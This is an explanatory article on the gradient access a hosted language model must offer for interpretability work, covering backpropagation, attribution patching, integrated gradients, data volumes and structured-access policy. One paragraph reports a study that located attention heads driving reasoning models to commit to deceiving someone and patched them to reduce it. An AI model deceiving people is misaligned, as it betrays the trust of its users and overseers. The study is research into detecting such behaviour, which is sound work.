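# What gradient access to a hosted language model must expose for attribution and optimization research

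## What a gradient request consists of

Gradient access lets outside researchers study a language model hosted by a company or institute. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, which the host often keeps private. Researchers send text and receive gradients along with the model's reply. These gradients measure how strongly a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a particular answer, responds to small changes in the weights, the input or the intermediate values the model computes.

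Interpretability researchers try to explain what goes on inside language models. They use gradients for attribution (working out which parts of the input or the model produced an answer) and optimization (searching for an input or an internal change that produces a chosen answer).

A request for a gradient must specify which output to differentiate and with respect to which internal values, because a model can have thousands of outputs and millions of internal values. Suppose a researcher sends a hosted model the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the model continues with "Mary". The researcher wants to know which parts of the model led it to predict "Mary" rather than "John". Nanda's blog post *Attribution Patching* (March 2023) works through this sentence on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with public weights. With the weights on their own machine,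 the researcher could find out with a few lines of code. Without them, the researcher depends on what the host decides to return. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues noted in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) that commercial APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another) offered neither gradients nor internal values.

### From text to a prediction

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model has a table that gives each token in its vocabulary a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding.

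Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as an embedding, a stack of blocks and a final "unembedding". At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector holds hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

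Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel, and each head reads from the residual stream at some tokens and writes to it at another. The MLP layer works on each position separately, through a large set of units called neurons. In models that generate text, attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the eighth token cannot affect what the model computes at the fifth.

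An activation is any vector or number that the model computes between input and output. Examples are the residual stream at layer 7 and position 3, the output of a single head, and the value of a single neuron. A hook point is a named place in the model where a researcher can read, change or differentiate an activation.

After the last layer, the unembedding turns the residual stream at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the log-probability of a token with logit z is

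log p = z − log Σ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The subtracted term is the same for every token. It therefore cancels when one compares two of them, and the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" equals the difference between their log-probabilities. Nanda measures the model's preference by this logit difference. On GPT-2 Small it comes to about 3, which makes the right name some twenty times as probable as the wrong one (e³ ≈ 20). The subtraction also removes whatever raises both names equally, such as the machinery that recognizes that a name should come next.

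### The gradient and the backward pass

The forward pass computes the logits from the tokens. Before differentiating, the researcher must reduce the logits to a single number, such as the logit difference, called the objective. People who train models usually call it a loss because they want it to be small.

The gradient of an objective M with respect to a vector a is a vector of the same length as a. Its i-th entry is the partial derivative ∂M/∂aᵢ, the rate at which M changes as aᵢ changes and the other entries stay fixed.

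An example small enough to check by hand will be useful for comparing methods. Take an activation with two entries, a = (2, 1), and let the rest of the model compute

M = 3·a₁·a₂.

Suppose M = 3·a₁·a₂, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. Then M = 6. The partial derivatives are ∂M/∂a₁ = 3·a₂ = 3 and ∂M/∂a₂ = 3·a₁ = 6, so the gradient is (3, 6). Increasing a₁ by 0.1 increases M by 0.3, which matches the gradient estimate. If both entries increase by 0.1, the gradient estimate of M is 6.9, but the true value is 3 × 2.1 × 1.1 = 6.93. The missing 0.03 comes from the two changes acting together. Gradients leave out such effects, and how much that matters depends on the size of the change and the shape of the function.

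One way to find a gradient is to nudge each entry in turn and run the model again, at a cost of at least one extra forward pass per entry. For the activations of a language model that could mean millions of passes. The practical alternative is the backward pass, also known as backpropagation or reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, describe it in two phases:

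1. The software runs the computation forward. It keeps the intermediate values and a record of which value depended on which.
2. It starts again from the output, where the derivative of M with respect to itself is 1, and goes through the operations in reverse order. At each operation the chain rule turns the derivative with respect to the operation's result into derivatives with respect to the things that went into it. Where one value fed several later operations, the software adds up their contributions.

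In a transformer, the residual stream at layer 7 feeds every later layer as well as the final logits, so its gradient sums the contributions from the direct route to the output and from all the routes through later heads and neurons.

In a benchmark by Baydin and colleagues on a function of 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the function once, while nudging the variables took about 29 times as long. The gap grows with the number of variables. But the backward method requires the software to keep the forward values in memory until the backward pass has used them.

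A single backward pass computes the derivative of the objective M with respect to every intermediate value between M and the quantities whose gradients were requested. In principle, a host can therefore return the gradient at any tensor M depends on (a tensor is an array of numbers of any shape, including a single vector or matrix). The gradient is zero at tensors M does not depend on. For example, if M is a logit at the fifth token, the gradient at the eighth token's embedding is zero because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

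### Seed gradients and vector-Jacobian products

A gradient request differentiates a single number because one backward pass cannot return separate derivatives for every output. A model's raw output at one position is a vector of logits, 50,257 of them in GPT-2. The derivatives of m outputs with respect to n inputs form the Jacobian J, a matrix with m rows and n columns whose entry in row i and column j is ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ. A backward pass takes a vector u, called the seed gradient, with one entry per output. It computes the vector-Jacobian product uᵀJ, which is the sum of the rows of J after each is multiplied by the matching entry of u. Computing the full matrix row by row would require a separate backward pass for each of the 50,257 logits.

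The small example can run one step further back. Suppose the activation a came from an earlier activation b = (1, 1) through a₁ = 2·b₁ and a₂ = b₁·b₂, which gives a = (2, 1) as before. At this point the Jacobian of a with respect to b has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The seed is the gradient already found at a, namely (3, 6). The vector-Jacobian product is

3·(2, 0) + 6·(1, 1) = (12, 6).

Substituting directly gives M = 6·b₁²·b₂, whose derivatives at (1, 1) are indeed 12 and 6.

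The last step required only the seed (3, 6), not the formula for M, so a user could in principle work out the objective locally and send the host only a seed. A seed and an objective are nearly equivalent. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that taking the product of a vector output with a fixed vector u gives a single number, and the ordinary gradient of that number is the vector-Jacobian product. The seed (3, 6) therefore corresponds to the objective 3·a₁ + 6·a₂, with the 3 and the 6 held constant. This objective matches M only in its gradient at a = (2, 1). At a different a, the same M needs a different seed.

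PyTorch, a software library many researchers use to write this kind of code, makes the same division. Its function *torch.autograd.grad* takes the outputs to differentiate, the tensors to differentiate them with respect to, and a seed for each output, which the user may omit when the output is a single number. The documentation for that function calls the operation a vector-Jacobian product, but the page for *torch.autograd.backward* calls the same operation a Jacobian-vector product. Elsewhere, that second name refers to differentiation in the opposite direction. *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) defines a Jacobian-vector product as the change in the output when the input moves slightly in a given direction.

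### The five parts of a request

A gradient request is a single call to a hosted model to compute derivatives. It has five parts, and the host can set different limits on each.

| Part | What the user specifies | In the John and Mary case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text, or the vectors, that the model runs on | The sentence up to "gave the bag to" |
| Forward edits | Changes to activations, made before later layers run | None, or one head's output set to zero |
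| Objective | The single number to differentiate, or a seed gradient | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" at the last position |
| Tensors to differentiate with respect to | Hook points, layers and token positions | The residual stream at every layer and position |
| Returned values | What leaves the host's machines | The gradients, perhaps with the activations themselves |

Forward edits belong inside the request because they change the point at which the software takes the derivative. In the small example, setting a to (4, 1) raises M to 12 and changes the gradient from (3, 6) to (3, 12). A user with only the old gradient cannot compute the new one without knowing the function, which in a real model is the entire remaining network. Any method that needs gradients at edited values therefore needs a host that can apply the edit and then differentiate within one call.

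The user, or the host on the user's behalf, also has to name the tensors whose gradients should be returned. Otherwise, PyTorch's standard backward call stores gradients only for "leaf" tensors, the ones at which the computation starts, which in ordinary training are the weights. A host that simply exposed its training code would therefore return weight gradients and discard the activation gradients that the backward pass had also computed.

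A host can separate what it computes from what it returns. Suppose the user cares about only one direction in activation space, say (1, −1). If the gradient is (3, 6), the host can compute its dot product with that direction and return only the result, −3. In a real model, this would replace thousands of numbers with one, reducing traffic and revealing less about the model. Other users need more than the gradient. Some attribution methods multiply each gradient by its corresponding activation, so the host must also return the activations, or return the finished products instead. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built their research service around this separation. Each request contains the input, the edits and any further calculations, and the service returns only the values the user has marked for saving.

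### Weights, activations and inputs

A gradient with respect to the weights shows the effect of changing the model itself, since the weights are the same for every prompt. Training takes many small steps along such gradients. Activations exist only for a particular prompt, so a gradient with respect to them shows how the objective would respond if one head, neuron or residual stream vector had held a slightly different value on that prompt. This is close to what the researcher with the John and Mary sentence wants to know.

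A token is a choice from a list, with nothing halfway between "John" and "Mary", so the software differentiates with respect to the token's embedding, which is an ordinary vector. The gradient gives the user a direction in which to move that vector, but there may be no real token in that direction.

The three also differ greatly in size. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per position, and Nanda uses a prompt of 100 tokens with it to compare running costs. On such a prompt:

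- the gradient with respect to all the weights has about 1.5 billion entries;
- the gradient with respect to the residual stream, taken once per layer, has 7.68 million;
- the gradient with respect to the input embeddings has 160,000;
- the gradient at one layer and one position has 1,600.

Weight gradients can't easily replace the gradients at each position. If a layer multiplies the vector xₜ at each position t by the same weight matrix W, and gₜ is the gradient at the layer's output for that position, then the gradient with respect to W is the sum of gₜxₜᵀ over all positions. A researcher doing attribution wants the separate gₜ, which the sum combines. On a short prompt, a researcher who also had every xₜ could often solve for the gₜ, but only after downloading a matrix much larger than the gₜ themselves.

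The choice of how to define gradient access matters in policy documents. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), a white paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups the ways researchers can interact with a model into five categories: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information about it. Gradient access belongs to the inspection category. The paper introduces gradients as the updates that training makes to a model's parameters, and defines gradient access as observing the gradients of a given objective "with respect to model weights" on a given input.

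Most attribution and prompt-optimization methods need gradients with respect to tensors other than the parameters. A host that followed the definition literally would send the GPT-2 XL researcher 1.5 billion parameter gradients and none of the activation gradients they needed. The paper's own examples don't fit the definition well either. Its catalogue of API features lists Nanda's post as a work that uses gradient access, but Nanda holds the parameters fixed and takes gradients at activations, which he calls "a weird thing" to do. The catalogue also lists an article on feature visualization, which follows gradients back to the pixels of an input image. Bucknall and Trager probably meant gradient access broadly and described it by its most familiar use, but an engineer who builds from the written definition will provide only parameter gradients.

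According to the same catalogue, none of the APIs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered any gradients on August 10, 2023. Bucknall and Trager did not ask for them at that stage. Their proposed research API excludes all inspection and modification of model internals because they considered the internals sensitive and the methods that use them immature.

Bucknall and Trager based their taxonomy on 66 papers and 12 interviews. They gathered the papers between April 3 and 7, 2023, starting with 30 safety-related publications by five AI organizations and adding 36 works that cited them. Twenty-five of the papers dealt with interpretability. Of those, 14 used models that the researchers or their employers had built, 9 used models with public weights, 2 used a mixture, and none relied on an API alone. The lack of API-only studies fits one interviewee's view that for interpretability "you'd need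 everything", but it may also reflect where the search began, since staff at an AI company have less need of an API. Only two interviewees worked on interpretability.

A sample like this can show that published safety research already used a given form of access by early 2023. It is weak evidence of how common each form was across the field, and even weaker evidence about later years, because Nanda's post was about a month old when the search took place. One interviewee said that interpretability techniques were all "based on activations", which Bucknall and Trager took as a contrast with both weights and gradients. The survey doesn't show which gradients researchers need, because it counts "inspecting gradients" as a single form of access, whether a paper differentiated with respect to weights, activations or inputs.

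## Attribution patching: gradients at internal activations

Attribution patching uses gradients at activations to estimate how much each part of a model contributed to a particular output. It is a fast approximation to activation patching, which needs no gradients but has to run the model once for every part it tests.

### Activation patching

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one detail. The model shows the behavior of interest on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name. The corrupted prompt reads "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave the bag to", and the model gives "Mary" and "John" roughly equal probability, so the logit difference falls from about 3 to near 0.

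The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations. They then run the clean prompt, overwrite one activation with its saved value, and let the later layers compute from there. If a is the activation's clean value and a′ its corrupted value, the effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a′) − M(a),

where M is the objective (here the logit difference) as a function of that one activation. Suppose overwriting one head's output at the last position lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1. Then Δ = −2, and the head's output evidently carried much of the information that separates the two prompts.

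Researchers also patch in the other direction, writing clean activations into the corrupted run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calls this denoising and explains that it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising, which writes corrupted activations into the clean run, tests whether the activation is necessary.

Each patch requires a forward pass, and a large model has many activations to patch. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand forward passes per second, patching all of them would take a month for a single pair of prompts.

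### The first-order approximation

A gradient predicts how M changes when an activation moves a little. Attribution patching applies the same prediction to the whole distance between the clean and corrupted values. Write δ = a′ − a for that difference. The first-order Taylor expansion of M around a is

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ,

so the estimated effect of the patch is

Δ ≈ (a′ − a)·∇M(a).

In the small example, M = 3·a₁·a₂, the clean activation is (2, 1), and the gradient there is (3, 6). If the corrupted activation is (3, 1.5), the patch adds (1, 0.5), and the estimated effect is 3·1 + 6·0.5 = 6. The true effect is 3·3·1.5 − 6 = 7.5. The estimate is 1.5 too low, again because the two entries change together.

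The estimate can be too small or too large depending on where the researcher takes the gradient. At the corrupted activation, the gradient is (4.5, 9), and the estimated effect of patching back to (2, 1) is −4.5 − 4.5 = −9. The true effect is −7.5, so this estimate is too large in magnitude, while the estimate for patching in the opposite direction is too small.

The approximation saves time because one backward pass produces the gradient at every activation. The procedure has four steps:

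1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activations at the chosen hook points. This pass needs no gradients.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, save the same activations and compute M.
3. Run one backward pass from M to get the gradient at each of those hook points.
4. At each hook point and token position, subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

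According to Nanda, computing every patch the researcher might want takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. In the Chinchilla case, those three passes replace 2.7 billion. The subtraction in step 4 requires the two prompts to line up token by token, so researchers choose replacement names that are one token long.

A host can support all four steps without allowing any forward edits, but researchers usually want edits as well. Kramár and colleagues, for example, sort the activations by estimated effect and then run real patches from the top of the list, which shows which scores were too high. Patching from the top can miss activations whose scores were too low, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining activations, many at a time, to bound how large the missed effects could be.

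In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used the same sequence to study deception in four reasoning models. They compared a sentence in which the model commits to deceiving someone with an honest continuation of the same text, ranked the attention heads by attribution patching, and then actually patched the top heads. Patching 8 to 128 heads, depending on the model, lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4%. Patching randomly chosen heads mostly lowered it by less than 15%.

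The difference δ can come from a steering vector instead of a second prompt. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each layer's candidate vector by the gradient of the objective at that layer's residual stream to find where steering would most affect a reasoning model. A host can serve this with one forward and one backward pass if it lets the user upload the vectors or download the gradients.

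### Which tensors the host must expose

The hook points depend on which parts the researcher chooses. The table gives the size of the gradients for a model with 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, 64 heads and 32,768 neurons per layer, on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Each number takes two bytes. The last column gives the number of scores left after step 4.

| Parts to score | Where the host must take gradients | Gradient size | Scores |
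|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The running vector after each layer | 1.3 GB | 80,000 |
| Whole attention and MLP layers | Each layer's output, before the model adds it to the residual stream | 2.6 GB | 160,000 |
| Single heads | Each head's output, before the layer combines the heads | 1.3 GB | 5.1 million |
| Queries, keys and values | These three vectors in every head | 3.9 GB | 15.4 million |
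| Neurons | Each neuron's value | 5.2 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Edges between parts | A separate input for every head's query, key and value, and for every MLP layer | 253 GB | 39.7 million, summed over positions |

The host should expose each neuron's value after its nonlinear function. Kramár and colleagues use that hook point because M is closer to linear there. Actually patching a neuron before or after the function has the same effect, but the gradient estimates of that effect differ.

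An edge is a connection from one part of the model to a later one, such as from a head in layer 2 to the query of a head in layer 5. Researchers score edges to find circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out a particular task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, showed that edges need no extra backward passes. The input to a later part v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts, so a change in any one of those outputs changes the input by the same amount. The gradient at v's input therefore serves every edge that ends there. The score of the edge from u to v is

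(u's corrupted output − u's clean output)·(gradient of M at v's input).

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 432 query, key and value inputs. Adding the 12 MLP inputs and the input to the unembedding brings the total to 445 gradients per position. The edges into these inputs come from 157 outputs: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Together, these inputs and outputs cover all 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues count in the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

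In ordinary model code, all the heads in a layer read these inputs from the same vector, and the backward pass adds their gradients together before a hook point on that vector can capture them separately. To support edge attribution, the host has to give each head's query, key and value its own copy of the vector, which is why the gradients in the table grow to 253 GB. The gradients at the queries, keys and values themselves are much smaller, but a user who downloaded those instead would need the model's weights to carry them back to the residual stream.

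### Saturated attention

Attention is a common source of wrong attribution scores. An attention head computes the dot product of a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. A softmax turns these dot products, called attention scores, into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

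When one attention score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and small changes barely move it. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first scores higher by 8, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. If a patch to the query lowers the score difference by 10, to −2, the weight drops to 0.12 and the head reads mostly from the other position. But the slope of the softmax at the starting point is only 0.00034, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.003, which is more than 250 times too small.

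Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a patched query, the corrected score is

Σₖ (A′ₖ − Aₖ)·∂M/∂Aₖ,

where Aₖ is the clean attention weight on position k and A′ₖ is the weight that results from combining the corrupted query with the clean keys. A similar formula handles keys. Correcting all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes. The full method, AtP\*, adds a second correction called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed at a time.

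The formula requires gradients at the attention weights, but a host may not store those weights. For the 80-layer model, they fill a 1,000-by-1,000 table in each of 5,120 heads, or about 10 GB in total, and the size grows with the square of the prompt length. Fused attention code avoids storing these tables. It computes the scores in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the head's output, discards the block, and recomputes it during the backward pass. A hook therefore has no full tensor of attention weights to attach to. The host could switch to slower code that builds the full tables, at least for requests that need these gradients.

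The user can also reconstruct the missing gradient. The head's output at a position is Σₖ Aₖvₖ, where vₖ is the value vector at position k, so

∂M/∂Aₖ = g·vₖ,

where g is the gradient at the head's output. A host that returns this gradient, together with the queries, keys and values from both prompts, has supplied everything the correction needs. The queries and keys must be the final versions that enter the dot product, after the model has added any position information to them.

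The correction still treats patches one at a time. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports cases where removing the two largest attention scores together has a bigger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When only one score is removed, the softmax shifts its weight to the other, so each looks unimportant alone. Such cases appeared in every input studied. Actually patching one activation at a time misses these interactions too.

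### Objectives, and the prompt at which to differentiate

Most studies differentiate either a logit difference or a log-probability, usually on the clean prompt. Syed et al. and Hanna et al. use the logit difference for the John and Mary task. Kramár et al. use the negative log-probability of the clean prompt's next token, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer.

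The logit-difference and log-probability objectives behave differently when the model is confident. The derivative of a logit difference with respect to the two logits is always 1 and −1. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. When p is 0.999, this is 0.001, so the backward pass starts with a gradient near zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this saturation and add that a log-probability can't distinguish a patch that favors the right answer from one that raises both answers. However, the logit difference requires choosing a specific wrong answer, and Kramár and colleagues point out that this choice may mean little when several continuations are plausible.

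Some tasks need a metric that covers more than one or two tokens. For a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all two-digit endings above 41 and subtract the probabilities of the rest. Merrill and Srivastava score a whole sentence by its log-probability.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It suits any task, because the researcher can compare the patched model's whole prediction with the clean one and need not pick out particular tokens. It works for activation patching but fails for attribution patching on the clean prompt, as both Syed and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues explain. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of token j is

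pⱼ − pⱼ(clean),

where pⱼ is the model's current probability for the token. On the clean prompt the two terms are equal, so the gradient is zero everywhere and so is every score.

The divergence becomes usable once the researcher takes the gradient at a different input. One option is the corrupted prompt, since Nanda notes in *How to think about activation patching* that attribution patching works the same way in both directions. Another is to average gradients at blends of the two prompts, as Hanna and colleagues do and as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes. In either case, the host must hold the clean prediction fixed as a reference while it differentiates on a different input. Venhoff and colleagues also describe their metric as a KL divergence, but their reference must be something other than the unedited model's own prediction, or their scores would all be zero.

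### Returning scores instead of gradients

The residual-stream gradients for the 80-layer model contain 80 × 1,000 × 8,192 = 655 million numbers, or 1.3 GB at two bytes each. To finish the calculation locally, the user also needs either the difference between the two prompts' activations, which brings the download to 2.6 GB, or both sets of activations, which brings it to 3.9 GB. If the host runs both prompts and computes the dot products, it returns 80,000 numbers (160 KB), one for each layer and position.

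The saving is largest where the vectors are long. It disappears for neurons, because each neuron is a single number and its score takes up as much space as its gradient. To return less data for neurons, the host would have to send only the highest scores or sum them over positions, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does with its own scores.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the volume further, but the host has to take the absolute value of each score first. Kramár and colleagues do this because a head that raises M on some prompts and lowers it on others could otherwise appear to have no effect. Researchers can't do this themselves if the host returns only the plain average.

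If the host returns only the finished scores, the researcher has to send a new request for each new comparison and can't apply the attention correction afterwards, because the scores don't include the values it requires. With the full gradient, the researcher can try a second corrupted prompt, or test any other direction in activation space, without another backward pass on the clean prompt.

Large contributions can also cancel in a dot product. In the small example, take a patch of (2, −1). The products are 3·2 = 6 and 6·(−1) = −6, so the score is 0. The true effect is −6, since the patched activation is (4, 0) and M falls from 6 to 0. A researcher who saw the separate products, and not just their sum, would notice two large numbers of opposite sign and might run a real patch.

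### How reliable the scores are

Attribution patching is better at finding the important parts of a model than at measuring how important they are. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with the effects of real patches on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The fit was weak (R² of 0.27), and the scores tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. Still, across three tasks taken together, the circuits they built from such scores matched earlier hand-made circuits better than did circuits from a method based on real patches.

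Kramár and colleagues measured how quickly different methods find the activations with the largest true effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried. They did not check the sizes of the scores, and they studied only small parts of the model, such as neurons and the vectors inside attention heads. For whole layers they suggest real patching, because a larger change is more likely to fall outside the range where a gradient is accurate.

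*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how far the scores were from the true effects. It averaged the errors for the five parts with the largest true effects and divided by the range of true effects. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the resulting error ran from 7% to 69%. The task mattered at least as much as the model. Llama-3.1-8B had an error of about 20% on the John and Mary task and 53% on recalling facts. Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested, had an error of 61% on recalling facts.

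Errors of this size can push an important part far down the ranking. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and find that the curvature of the patched part's own function barely predicts the error. They propose a second-order correction, which requires differentiating twice.

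*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) gives the sharpest contrast between two models. It examines π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which control robots by producing movements from camera images and a written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions in five ways, such as replacing words with synonyms or swapping "left" and "right". They scored the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements, using the error in the predicted movement as the objective, and then ran real patches on some of the layers.

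The attribution patching scores correlated with the real effects at 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but at 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The worst disagreement in π0.5 came from swapped directions, where attribution patching predicted a positive effect and real patching gave a negative one. Leaving those cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097.

The two models differ in too many ways to say which difference is responsible. The paper's formula also takes the gradient on the corrupted run, but the experiment it describes replaces clean activations with corrupted ones, which requires the gradient on the clean run. Using the wrong gradient could weaken a correlation, though it would probably have hurt GR00T N1.7 as well.

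Real patches can be used to correct scores as well as test them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that most errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons, took the median error and added it to the score of every neuron they had not patched. With 256 real patches per layer on Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to patch the highest-scoring neurons. The correction also reduced error on a model with 32 billion parameters.

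The errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error on a few prompts, then used it to cut the error in the head's average effect on factual questions by 75% to 79%, without running real patches on the new prompts. Beyond the gradients already used, the method needs only the host's permission to make forward edits.

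## Integrated gradients: gradients along a path of edited values

Attribution patching goes wrong when the gradient changes between the clean and the corrupted value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole distance instead of taking it at one end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to score the inputs of a model, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and draws a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. The score of entry i is

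IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where M is the objective and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average of the gradient along the line.

Integrated gradients is meant for functions that flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, f changes by 1, but its gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient gives x a score of zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, so the integrated gradients score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. A saturated attention head has the same shape, flat at the clean value and steep further on.

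The scores always add up to M(x) − M(x′), a property called completeness. Each small step along the line changes M by the gradient times the step, and these changes add up to the total. Completeness does not determine each input's share. If M is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients credits x₁ with the entire change. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, credits each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective", but they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that proofs of this kind choose the class of methods in advance.

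### Why one midpoint is sometimes enough

In the small example, M = 3·a₁·a₂, the patch moves a from (2, 1) to (3, 1.5), and M rises by 7.5. The product of the gradient and the patch (1, 0.5) is 6 at the clean end and 9 at the corrupted end. At the midpoint, (2.5, 1.25), the gradient is (3.75, 7.5), and the product is 3.75 + 3.75 = 7.5, which is exact. The midpoint gradient also gives the true effect of the patch (2, −1), which attribution patching scored at 0. Halfway along that patch the gradient is (1.5, 9), and the product is 2·1.5 − 9 = −6.

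This works because M is quadratic, so its gradient changes at a constant rate along any straight line and the average gradient equals the gradient at the midpoint. A real network's gradient may not change at a constant rate. For the flattening function with an input of 4 instead of 2, the midpoint is 2, where the gradient is zero, so using the midpoint alone gives a total of 0. The average gradient at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 is 1/4, and multiplying it by the input of 4 gives the correct total of 1.

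### What the host has to accept

For the John and Mary prompts, the path runs from the embedding of "Sally" to the embedding of "John" at the position where the prompts differ. The points between them are vectors that don't match any token's embedding. Hanna and colleagues note that a blend of two inputs exists only as embeddings, not as a string, so researchers cannot run the method through an interface that accepts only text.

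The host therefore has to accept either a vector in place of a token or a forward edit at the hook point where the embeddings enter the model. It must then differentiate at the edited value within the same call, because M no longer depends on the original activation once an edit has overwritten it, and the gradient with respect to the original would be zero.

The host can blend the inputs itself, so the user only needs to upload two prompts and a list of values for α, which take a few kilobytes. Uploading the blended inputs would take 16 MB each for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, with embeddings of 8,192 numbers at two bytes per number.

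If a service returns gradients but accepts only text, researchers can still average the gradients at the two ends of the path, since both ends are real prompts. Hanna and colleagues tested this average as a low-compute baseline for finding circuits in GPT-2 Small, and their multi-step method beat it on only one of six tasks. The average is also exact in the small example, where (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. But it can be inaccurate when the bend lies near one end. For the flattening function with an input of 4, it estimates a change of 2, twice the true change.

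### Tokens, single components and whole circuits

The number of passes depends on which values change along the path. The table assumes the 80-layer model from the previous section and typical step counts.

| What the user scores | What moves along the path | Passes for m steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | The input embeddings | m forward, m backward | 100 steps: 100 forward, 100 backward |
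| Internal components, one layer's output at a time | That output, while later layers recompute | m forward and m backward for each output, plus 2 forward | 10 steps, 160 outputs: 1,602 forward, 1,600 backward |
| All components at once (EAP-IG) | The input embeddings | m + 1 forward, m backward | 5 steps: 6 forward, 5 backward |

To score an input token, the user adds up the scores of all the entries in its embedding. The steps along the path don't depend on one another, so the host can run them as a batch.

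For an internal component, the user runs the clean prompt, replaces the component's output with a blend of its clean and corrupted values, and takes the gradient there. By completeness, the scores of the component's entries add up to the effect of patching it. A single forward pass with the patch gives the same total, so the extra passes only show how it divides among the entries. This division is useful for a layer with thousands of neurons or features, but hardly worth computing for one attention head.

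Components in the same layer can share a run if none of them feeds another, but different layers need separate runs. If the user blended layers 3 and 4 in the same run, the edit at layer 4 would overwrite the changes that the edit at layer 3 caused there. The compute required therefore grows with the number of steps times the depth of the model. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters or more. Their second-order correction is one of several substitutes that need less compute. AutoCircuit, a software library for finding circuits, blends every component in the same run anyway. Hanna and colleagues found that their own method gave more faithful circuits on five of six tasks.

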